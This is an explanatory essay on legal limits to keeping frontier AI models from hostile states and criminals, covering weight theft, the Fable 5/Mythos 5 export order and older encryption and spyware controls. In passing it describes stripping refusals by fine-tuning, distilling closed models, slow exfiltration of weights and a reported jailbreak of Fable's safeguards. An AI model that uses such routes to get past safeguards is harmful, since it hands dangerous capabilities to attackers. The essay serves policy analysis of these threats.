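# Can law stop state and criminal attackers from obtaining frontier AI models?

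## Model weights, the attackers and the routes to a capable model

A frontier model is one of the most generally capable AI models of its time. Few companies can afford to train one, and they have reason to guard it, since a model that finds software flaws for paying customers can also find them for a hostile intelligence service or an extortion gang. Governments that want to keep such models from foreign states, hacking groups and criminals have several legal tools. The best known is the export control, which requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or users, or for certain uses. Legislators can also require developers to secure their models, or restrict the sale of the chips that models run on. How much these laws can achieve depends on what an attacker has to obtain, who the attacker is, and how many routes lead to the model.

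### What the holder of the weights has

To obtain a language model, an attacker mainly needs a file containing its weights. The model turns text into numbers, multiplies these by the weights, which are a very large set of other numbers, and converts the result into a prediction of the text that should follow. Training starts with weights that produce noise and adjusts them a little at a time, over an enormous body of text, until the predictions are good. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes the finished weights as "essentially the 'knowledge' of the model".

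The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls and sells access over the internet, so customers receive the model's answers but never the weights file. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file for anyone to download. The French company Mistral did this in late October 2026 with Large 4, a model of about one trillion weights (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). "Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open-source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many open-weight releases leave out the training data or the full code, so nobody outside the company could rebuild the model from scratch. The weights are enough for someone who only wants to use the model or change its behaviour.

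The developer of a hosted model can log requests, notice suspicious patterns, close accounts, quickly tighten filters or withdraw the model from sale. It has none of these controls over a copy of the weights that someone else holds, and it cannot recall that copy. Holders of open weights can run them on their own computers or on machines rented from a cloud company. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, observed that this limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse.

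Safeguards are the measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or block its answers. Someone who obtains the weights also gets the refusals trained into the model, but not the filters that run on the developer's servers. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses on average 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests drawn from three test sets, the highest rate it measured among open models. This is the company's own figure, and it applies to the model as downloaded. Whoever holds the weights can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small dataset at a small fraction of the original cost, and this can remove the refusals. Özcan and colleagues say that altering a model's outputs in this way takes minimal cost and effort. Mistral advertises the freedom to customise Large 4 as one of the attractions of the release.

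A thief who copies a closed model ends up in much the same position as someone who downloads an open one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), lists only two other things the thief would need, which are the computing power to run the model and its architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections). RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and an attacker might work it out from the structure of the weights file. The thief would not get the developer's later versions of the model.

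### Copying the file and running it

A model of 1.05 trillion weights, about the size of Large 4, takes up 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits, if each weight is stored in one byte. A link that carries 10 gigabits per second can transfer the file in 14 minutes.

Real transfers run somewhat below the nominal speed of a link, but not by enough to matter. For example, the cloud company Hyperstack downloaded Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to four machines at once in about 32 minutes (*Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference*, 2026). The model has 2.8 trillion weights, most of them stored in about half a byte each. Hyperstack measured the file at 1.56 terabytes, so each machine received roughly 6.5 gigabits per second.

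RAND nonetheless counted the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender, since a company can watch for or cap an outflow of terabytes. That advantage is limited. At 100 megabits per second, the same 1.05 terabytes take a little over 23 hours to transfer. At one megabit per second, which might pass for ordinary traffic, they take 97 days. That is too slow for an attacker in a hurry, but RAND also reports that most advanced persistent threats go undiscovered for years. A government trying to enforce a licence requirement is in a worse position than the company, because there is no physical shipment to inspect at the border. SIPRI notes that such intangible transfers are far less visible to export-control authorities than shipments, and that the authorities have to rely on audits and digital forensics to prove a violation.

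Running the copy takes more equipment than making it. Large models run on accelerator chips, processors built for the multiplications described above, and the chips must together hold all the weights in memory, even if the model uses only a small part of them for each word. Large 4 activates 49 billion of its trillion weights at a time, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, but the next word may need different ones. Just storing the 1.05 terabytes of weights takes at least 14 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or eight H200s, which have 141. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. Moonshot's *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide*, written for an earlier model of about one trillion weights, gives 16 H200s, or two ordinary AI servers, as the smallest practical cluster at one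 byte per weight. Compressing the weights to half a byte each, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat, would let them fit on one server with eight H100s.

The bigger Kimi K3 barely fits on one machine with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, and needs at least 16 B200s, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of a widely used program for running models. Hyperstack ran it on a set of 32 older H100s that rented for $64 an hour, though H100s are not on the recommended list. Hyperstack sells chips by the hour, so it has an interest in making this look easy, but its published logs show the model ready to answer eleven minutes after launch.

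By Franzen's account, Mistral used 4,000 chips for about two months to train Large 4. That is about 250 times the number needed to run a copy, though the comparison is rough because the chips are of different types. The gap explains why an attacker would rather steal a finished model than train one.

### Who the attackers are

State laboratories and companies want a capable model in order to use it, study it or build on it. They have their own engineers and data centres, can wait years for a result, and may need thousands of chips to run a copy for an army or a national market. Advanced persistent threat (APT) groups are well-funded hacking groups, usually tied to a state, that are skilled at breaking into targets and keeping long-term access to them. An APT group might steal weights for a state laboratory, or it might want a model for its own hacking, in which case it would have to borrow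 chips from its sponsor or rent them. Criminals generally want to make money quickly. They rent the computing power they need, and many will drop a well-defended target for an easier one.

RAND's scale of "operational capacity" quantifies the differences in money, staff and time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, reprints the scale. The last column below is a separate calculation of how long the same budget would cover renting Hyperstack's 32 chips at $64 an hour.

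| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget for one operation | Rental the budget would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | 16 hours |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | 6.5 days |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million | 1.8 years |
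| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million | 18 years |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their highest priorities | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | No practical limit |

Judging by the rental column, the cost of running one copy would stop amateurs but few other attackers. A criminal syndicate with a million dollars could run a very large model for more than a year if someone would rent it the chips.

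The scale measures the capacity to break in, so it leaves out a state-backed company that owns many chips but never hacks anybody. OC3 groups outside gangs with insiders, who have little money but may already have access to the weights. The budgets understate what states can do, because an agency that has spent years building tools and footholds can run one more operation for little extra money. RAND cites an allocation of at least $3.7 billion for US military cyber operations in 2020, and an alleged $400 million to $800 million for those of North Korea, a poor country. The experts RAND consulted agreed much less about what the top two classes could do than about the lower three, so the estimates are weakest for the attackers who worry governments most.

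### The routes

Stealing a closed model's weights gives the attacker an exact copy of the model. RAND catalogued 38 techniques that could contribute to such a theft, from exploiting unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It also matches each class of attacker to a security level, from SL1 to SL5, that would probably stop them.

Anyone, from a government ministry to a teenager, can download published weights without breaking into a system. This route is limited by what developers choose to publish and by how far the best open-weight model trails the best closed one. When a developer distributes the weights through a peer-to-peer network, as Mistral did with its earlier model Mixtral 8x7B, users pass copies directly to one another, so there is no central server to shut down.

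Hosted access lets an attacker use a model without possessing its weights. The attacker can buy access under its own name, under a false name or through an intermediary, or use stolen credentials. The developer's filters and monitoring stay in place, and the attacker loses access if the developer closes the account. But the attacker needs no chips of its own and can use the newest model on sale.

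An attacker with access to a closed model can copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means collecting a large number of its answers and training another model on them. RAND lists distillation as an attack technique, although no file leaves the developer's servers. The new model is weaker than the original in places, but the attacker has its weights and can keep using it after losing access to the original.

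Training a model independently requires chips, data and know-how, but not access to anyone else's model. The need for chips shrinks as methods improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Spies can speed this up by stealing better methods. Methods are harder to guard than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and employees' memories, and someone may be able to explain a useful one in a short chat at a conference.

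Fine-tuning supplements these routes by adapting a model that the attacker has already stolen or downloaded, or one that the developer lets customers adjust on the developer's own machines. An attacker can also combine routes, for instance by downloading an open-weight model, training it on answers from a closed one and then fine-tuning away its refusals.

On most of these routes, the attacker is the hardest person for the law to reach. A thief working for a foreign intelligence service, for example, will ignore licensing rules. But the law can require developers to protect the weights they store, and it can also regulate publishers of open weights, sellers of hosted access and chip manufacturers, as long as they do business where it applies.

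### Three standards for judging a control

A control prevents acquisition if the attacker doesn't get a model with the capability in question while that capability still matters. Keeping one file safe is not enough, because an equally capable model from another source would be just as useful to the attacker.

A control delays acquisition if the attacker gets the capability later than they otherwise would have. The delay depends on the other routes. If *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on stand for the time each route would take, the attacker has the capability after

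*T* = min(*T*₁, *T*₂, …),

the shortest of them. Blocking a route changes nothing unless it was the quickest, and then it gains only the difference between the quickest and the next. Suppose that a group could steal a model within six months, and that somebody will publish an open-weight model of equal ability after ten. A law that made theft impossible would buy four months. The second figure in such a sum is often the capability lag, the time between a frontier model and the first open-weight model of equal measured ability.

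A control burdens attackers without delaying them if they get a model just as soon but need more money or staff, run a greater risk of exposure, or have to settle for a worse model. The size of that burden depends on the least demanding route still open to them, rather than the quickest.

Whether a law counts as working may depend on the attacker as well as the standard used to judge it. A security requirement that added a million dollars to the cost of stealing a model would put theft out of reach for the individual hackers in RAND's two lowest classes. The added cost would equal a criminal syndicate's entire budget for an operation, and most syndicates would presumably look elsewhere. For a state that will spend a billion dollars on its highest priorities, it would be a thousandth of that sum and might not delay the theft by a day. If an open-weight model of equal ability is already online,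 all of these attackers can download it.

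## How US export-control law reaches an AI model

Attackers can ignore a licence requirement, but it binds the American companies that train many of the most capable closed models. The requirement comes from the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. These regulations cover civilian goods and know-how that also have military uses. In June 2026 Commerce used them to bar Anthropic from serving its two newest models to foreigners without a licence, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Whether Commerce had the power to do this depends on a licensing test that officials designed for things people ship or hand over.

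### The licensing test

An exporter first asks whether the item is a commodity, software or technology, the three categories the regulations cover. The statute defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of some other item, according to a 2026 Mondaq article by the law firm Mayer Brown. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers model weights the cleanest fit for these rules because they are the technology itself. Services have traditionally fallen outside the regulations. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that a company renting out computing capacity exports nothing, since it sends the customer no commodity, software or technology.

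If the regulations apply, the exporter looks for the item on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a classification number; 3A090, for example, covers advanced AI chips. An item without an entry can go to most buyers for most uses without a licence.

The exporter must then decide whether the transaction is an export. Sending an item out of the United States in any manner counts. Similar rules apply to sending it from one foreign country to another (a re-export) and to passing it to someone else within a foreign country (an in-country transfer). A deemed export occurs when someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. If an Indian engineer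 on a work visa opens a file of controlled weights in San Francisco, the law treats her employer as having exported them to India.

Whether an export needs a licence depends on the destination, the recipient and the use. BIS can also require a licence for an unlisted item if it sees an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a recipient such as a Chinese or Russian military-intelligence service. It normally sets such requirements in published rules, but it can also bind a single company immediately by sending it a confidential "is-informed" letter. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

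Even when an export would normally require a licence, the exporter may not need to apply for one. A licence exception lets a class of shipments go ahead without an application. The exclusion for published technology takes an item out of the regulations entirely, so it can be checked first. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay on the Anthropic case, describes the exclusion as covering software already in wide circulation. Once a developer has posted weights for anyone to download, a ministry in Beijing can download them without anyone needing a licence under these regulations. The exclusion reflects First Amendment protection for free access to information, so the Constitution may limit how far Congress can narrow it.

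### Entry 4E091, the control on closed weights

For 22 months the regulations contained an entry for model weights, but BIS never enforced it. BIS created the entry, 4E091, in January 2025 in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. About 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need three months to perform that many operations, if each sustained 400 trillion a second.

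The rule required a licence to send such weights to any user in any country, subject to exceptions. BIS reasoned that each export raised the risk of theft or diversion, even when the recipient was a vetted company in an allied state with good controls of its own.

The law firm King & Spalding explained that the entry did not cover open weights, whatever the size of the model. The *AI Diffusion Rule*'s security guidelines for overseas data centres also exempt "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A company that needed a licence to send its weights to a bank in Brazil could therefore publish them worldwide without one.

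Published models also raised the threshold. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the entry did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. If a developer had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model below that figure would have been exempt. The drafters evidently saw little point in guarding closed weights when something comparable was free to download. But they compared models by computation, which is only a rough measure of ability. A closed model can be far more capable than an open one trained with the same computation, and the entry would still have exempted it. Fine-tuning had a separate threshold, which was the higher of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model.

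BIS also applied the control to foreign developers. Weights produced abroad came under it if they were trained on chips subject to US control, as did fine-tuned or compressed versions of those weights.

The main exception let companies headquartered in a group of close allies receive controlled weights without a licence. They had to keep the weights out of Macau and countries under a US arms embargo (including China and Russia) and store them in a facility that met strict security conditions. Those conditions, which would have mattered much more to a thief than the licence requirement, included a cap on the output rate of every interface that led to the weights. If the cap was high enough for the whole file to leave within six months, operators could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined interface that they had secured against extraction. For a 1.05-terabyte file, that threshold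 is about half a megabit per second.

Companies never had to comply with these requirements. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had until May 15 to meet its main requirements and until January 2026 to meet the security conditions. Before May 15, BIS announced that it planned to rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to enforce it in the meantime, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reported.

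The formal rescission took another 18 months. BIS included it in a November 2026 rule that mainly restricts remote computing on advanced chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the agency's statement that the earlier rule "has never been enforced". According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the November rule removes the worldwide licensing framework. Entry 4E091 was part of the rescinded rule, so BIS presumably removed it too.

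Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both date the rescission to 2025, but an entry for closed weights was still in the regulations when Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June 2026. Commerce did not rely on that entry. It would have done little to restrict hosted access anyway, because BIS had stated in its conditions for approved data centres that those centres could offer API access to AI models (which lets programs send requests to a hosted model).

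### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Mythos was unusually good at finding software flaws, and Anthropic intended it for governments and selected companies. Fable was a weaker version for general sale, with safeguards meant to stop customers from using the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

Another company, reportedly Amazon, told officials that researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix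 its flaws. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed the same level of capability.

On June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The letter expressly covered deemed exports, so the order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* adds that the company had to apply through BIS's ordinary online portal and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply.

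Lutnick cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 Act, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to those regulations when there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

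Neither ground obviously supports an order of this breadth. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it calls a worldwide requirement that covers every foreign person, whatever the country or use, unprecedented. The power to set interim controls also comes with a procedure. The statute requires an interagency and public-notice process before Commerce treats something as an emerging technology. Four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick in a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), whether Commerce had followed that process, whether it had evaluated all models against the same standard, and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the capability that worried it.

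The order did not bar Anthropic from serving Americans, but the company could not reliably tell which customers were foreign persons, so within hours it disabled both models for every customer. It kept selling its other models.

Commerce eased its restrictions in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that he was satisfied with the safeguards for letting "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to the organisations named in an annex to the letter, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Lutnick did not mention Fable, so for a few days the stronger model was back in use while the weaker one, which had heavier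 safeguards, remained unavailable. This makes sense only if Commerce was reassured by knowing who the users were.

*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes a third letter, dated June 30, in which Lutnick dropped the requirement for both models 18 days after imposing it. Anthropic was then free to bring Fable back on July 1.

The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company, asked a federal court in Washington on June 23 to vacate the order. The company used Fable and has employees in Canada. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the court had little left to vacate.

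The government also got some of what it wanted without issuing an order. On June 26 another AI developer, which Mayer Brown does not name, said it would release its new models first to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. The government needs no statutory authority to make a request, and a company has good reason to agree when a competitor has just lost two products.

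At the start of December 2026, the control list probably had no entry for model weights, and the June 12 letter no longer restricted either model. As of mid-November, Congress had not enacted the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Commerce could still send another company the same kind of letter, and the company would have to comply first and dispute its legal basis afterwards.

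### Whether hosted access is an export

To call hosted access an export, Commerce has to show that Anthropic sends the model out of the country when it sends an answer to a customer abroad. For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce has to show that Anthropic releases the model to them.

The Harvard essay calls the second claim "a considerable stretch". When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. Mayer Brown adds that the industry has widely relied on three BIS advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Under these opinions, using software over the cloud is not an export as long as the provider transfers no technology or source code. It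 is also hard to explain why BIS pressed for the Remote Access Security Act if it already had the power that the bill would grant.

Commerce could answer that access to a model amounts to release because it allows distillation, and Anthropic has itself often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories distil its models. The essay responds by comparing hosted models with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers execute. An engineer can reconstruct source code from object code with a good deal of work, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If the possibility of laborious extraction does not make that a release of source code, it is hard to see why it should make access to a hosted model a release.

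The comparison covers only half of the order, though, because the exclusion for object code applies only to deemed exports. A company that sends controlled object code abroad is still exporting software. The comparison therefore helps Anthropic in the case of a Canadian user in Chicago, but for one in Toronto, Anthropic would have to rely on the simpler point that only an answer crossed the border.

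Distillation is a poor basis for the order in any case, because it requires answers in bulk. The order also covered foreign persons whose use would not help anyone rebuild Fable, such as a paralegal asking for a summary of a contract.

Commerce has a better argument if it treats the model's answers, rather than the model itself, as the export. Rozenshtein points out that the regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable writes working attack code for a hacker overseas, he has clearly received it, and Anthropic has arguably sent him controlled technology even though the weights did not move.

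But this argument supports a much narrower order than the one Lutnick signed. He imposed the requirement on the two models by name, without identifying any controlled item that their answers would help someone develop or use, and most of what people ask a general-purpose model has nothing to do with such items. To justify banning all answers because some are dangerous, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous ones. The company and the government disagreed on exactly that point. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the best defence of acting anyway, which is that if officials believe a jailbreak is exposing cyber capabilities to foreigners, the cautious course is to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. This is persuasive for a pause of a few days, but less so for a requirement with no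 end date.

The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic might invoke the exclusion for published software. This argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that users never receive the model, since a developer can hardly have published something that nobody received. It works better as a fallback if a court holds that access does release the model. Anthropic could then reply that it had already released Fable to the general public, but it could not make that argument for Mythos.

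Other legal powers also have gaps. The Treasury's sanctions reach a wider range of transactions, and those against Russia already cover some cloud-based services. But the statute behind them bars controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers may well count as such. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control in 0Y521, a holding category of the control list, with technical thresholds that apply to every developer. Other companies would then know whether their models were covered, but BIS would still have to show that access is an export. Under the law as it stood in 2026, Commerce probably had the weaker side of the argument over controlling access itself, but a respectable case for controlling particular outputs.

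### Attackers who lie about their nationality

Even if a court upheld an order like this one, its effect on an attacker would depend on how the developer complied. The penalties put pressure on the developer, but a hacker in Pyongyang or St Petersburg who lies about their nationality has little to fear from them.

If a developer only asked customers for their nationality, it would keep out only the honest ones. Checking identity documents would do more, because an attacker would need a stolen identity or an American willing to open the account. That could deter a hobbyist, but an intelligence service could easily afford either. Nationality is also a poor guide to intent. The order covered the Canadian employees of a legal-technology company but not an American extortionist.

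Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, so for 18 days no attacker could use Fable through an ordinary account, even by lying. If Anthropic is right that other public models could find the same flaws, attackers lost nothing, because they could use one of those instead. If Sacks is right about the danger, they lost a potent tool for those 18 days, after having had three days to use it. Either way, the order did not make the weights any harder to steal.

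The June 26 arrangement was harder to cheat. Anthropic could supply Mythos only to organisations that Commerce had named, so instead of making a false declaration, an attacker would have had to steal a login from one of those organisations or recruit someone who worked there. That would probably deter most criminals but few APT groups. Such a list also shuts out legitimate users who are not on it, including people who would have used the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

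## What controls on encryption, hacking tools, machine tools and nuclear technology achieved

Long before the order against Anthropic, the United States required export licences for strong encryption, another kind of software that anyone could copy. It restricted these exports until 2000 and later joined other states in trying to control spyware. Western governments also spent decades trying to keep advanced machine tools from the Soviet Union and uranium centrifuges from almost everyone. The results of these older controls are now roughly clear, so they offer some evidence of how well a licence requirement can stop a determined buyer.

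### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies read many foreign communications and wanted to keep doing so. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a ruling by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, quotes a State Department official who warned that the spread of cryptographic products would help foreign intelligence targets, including armies, terrorists and drug smugglers, hide information vital to national security. The State Department therefore licensed encryption software as a munition. In late 1996 President Clinton transferred control of civilian encryption products to the Commerce Department, which kept most of the restrictions.

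Companies could usually sell a weakened version of their encryption products abroad. For much of the 1990s that meant 40-bit keys, of which there are about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tried a million keys a second would try them all in 13 days. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so the same computer would need nearly 2,300 years for the 56-bit keys that American banks used.

In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program he had written to protect email with strong encryption. The Senate was then considering a resolution, later defeated, that makers of secure equipment should build in a way for the government to read messages. Zimmermann said in a court declaration, published by the digital-rights group EFF, that he wanted Americans to have PGP before it became illegal to use. Copies soon turned up abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated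 Zimmermann but dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

The rules also covered source code on a disk but not the same code on paper, a gap that PGP's supporters could use openly. The State Department allowed the export of a cryptography textbook but classified a floppy disk of the code printed in it as a munition. Zimmermann thought the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a public library, so in 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a $55 book. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported that, for version 5.0, activists took 12 volumes containing 6,000 pages of code to Norway and scanned them back into electronic form.

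The books had come out in mid-June 1997, and the lawfully exported code was on a University of Oslo website by mid-August. According to IEEE Cipher, a computer-security newsletter, somebody had posted the code on a Dutch site even earlier, without claiming that the export was legal.

Two professors challenged the rules in court. One of them, Daniel Bernstein, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, which filled less than four printed pages. He wrote it partly to show that the regulations were absurd, because they controlled encryption but not the one-way mathematical functions from which he could build it. The Ninth Circuit held in 1999 that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It also held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The judges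 objected in particular that officials could refuse a licence on vague national-security grounds, that a case referred to the president could wait indefinitely, and that rejected applicants could not go to court.

The other professor, Peter Junger, taught a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence for the electronic version if it contained controlled encryption software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that national security can outweigh that protection.

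Neither ruling settled the matter. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion when it agreed to rehear Bernstein's case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that Bernstein lost in 2003 for lack of standing, the legal right to bring the case. The Sixth Circuit sent Junger's claim back to the lower court to consider under the new rules. A licensing scheme with clear criteria, deadlines and judicial review might have survived both cases. The Ninth Circuit also expressed no opinion on object code, which resembles a file of weights more closely than source code does.

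The government relaxed its controls on encryption exports in stages. From the end of 1996 companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. In 1998 the government dropped that condition for 56-bit products and allowed stronger ones for banks and some other customers. From January 2000 companies could sell retail products of any strength to most countries after one technical review, and programmers could post source code publicly if they notified the government. According to the *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002), exporters by then needed licences only for specialised code-breaking tools and for products with an open interface that let buyers add other encryption.

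Meanwhile, the number of foreign suppliers had grown. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 of them used ciphers stronger than the 56-bit standard, and the researchers judged the products' average quality comparable to that of American ones. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the study, but the researchers listed the products so that anyone could check them. They also cite a government advisory committee's account of Brokat, a German company that won half of the European internet banking market after offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers.

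The U.S. Department of Commerce still said in 2001 that encryption controls "can be very effective", because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography. A 1996 study by Commerce and the National Security Agency, which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, gives this some support. It found that American software dominated world markets, but also that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser, so the controls probably kept a lot of ordinary foreign traffic readable for some years, though only the agencies know how much they learned in that time. The controls did little to stop a cartel or an intelligence service that sought stronger encryption.

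Many websites went on accepting weakened, export-grade encryption long after the policy had ended and there was no reason to use it. When a browser connects to a website, it sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and the site picks one. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker between the browser and the site could alter the list to ask for an export-grade key and then break that key. More than a third of sites with trusted certificates were vulnerable to this attack, called FREAK, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015).

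*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes Logjam, a related attack that worked on 8.4 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular web domains in early 2015. The researchers spent a week on preparatory calculations for each of the two numbers that most of these sites shared, and could then break an individual connection in a median of 70 seconds. The sites' users included Americans, although the export rules were never meant to weaken Americans' communications.

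### Intrusion software

Spyware was a newer target of export controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is a group of states that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use items to control. It now has 42 members, including the United States, most of the European Union and Russia. Every change to the lists needs consensus, but each member writes its own laws and decides which licences to grant. In December 2013, after researchers had found European spyware on the devices of Arab dissidents, the members added entries for "intrusion software", defined roughly as software that evades a device's defences to take data or run somebody else's instructions.

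The entries covered the systems that create, deliver and operate spyware, and the technology for developing it. They did not cover the spyware itself, because a victim who crossed a border with an infected phone would then have been an exporter. The control on development technology caused the trouble. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often writes an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, and sends it to the program's maker, who may be in another country. A licensing officer may see this as an export of technology for developing intrusion software.

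In May 2015, BIS proposed to apply the entries by requiring a licence for exports to every destination except Canada. It received more than 250 comments, most of them hostile. Google warned that it might need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences just to discuss flaws with its own staff and with outside researchers. Others feared the effect on schemes that pay outsiders to report bugs. BIS shelved the proposal, and American officials sought to renegotiate the entries with the other members.

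The revised text of December 2017 exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the control on technology. It also narrowed the software entry to tools for the generation, delivery, or "command and control" of intrusion software. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry, with a broad exception for ordinary security work.

The spyware trade continued. Feldstein and Kot (2023), of the Carnegie Endowment, counted at least 74 governments that had contracted with commercial firms for spyware or digital forensics since 2011. Many sales were legal because the vendors had export licences. Italy gave the Milan company Hacking Team a broad export authorisation under the new controls and revoked it only in 2016, after leaked files had exposed customers such as Sudan and Ethiopia. Israel follows the arrangement's control lists without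 being a member, and its defence ministry licensed NSO Group's sales of the phone spyware Pegasus. A government that wants good relations with the buyer, or a healthy domestic spyware industry, can follow the lists and still approve the sale.

### Machine tools

During the Cold War, Western states coordinated their controls through CoCom, an informal committee of Japan and nearly all NATO members. One of its aims was to keep Soviet submarines noisy. Hydrophones can pick up a badly shaped propeller at long range, and cutting a quiet one requires a large computer-controlled milling machine that can move its tool along many axes at once. CoCom members agreed not to sell such machines to the Soviet Union.

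In 1982 and 1983 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine shipped four nine-axis milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard despite CoCom's restrictions. The state-owned Norwegian arms company Kongsberg supplied the computers that controlled them. Toshiba Machine's export papers described simpler equipment that CoCom did not restrict. The contract was worth about $17 million.
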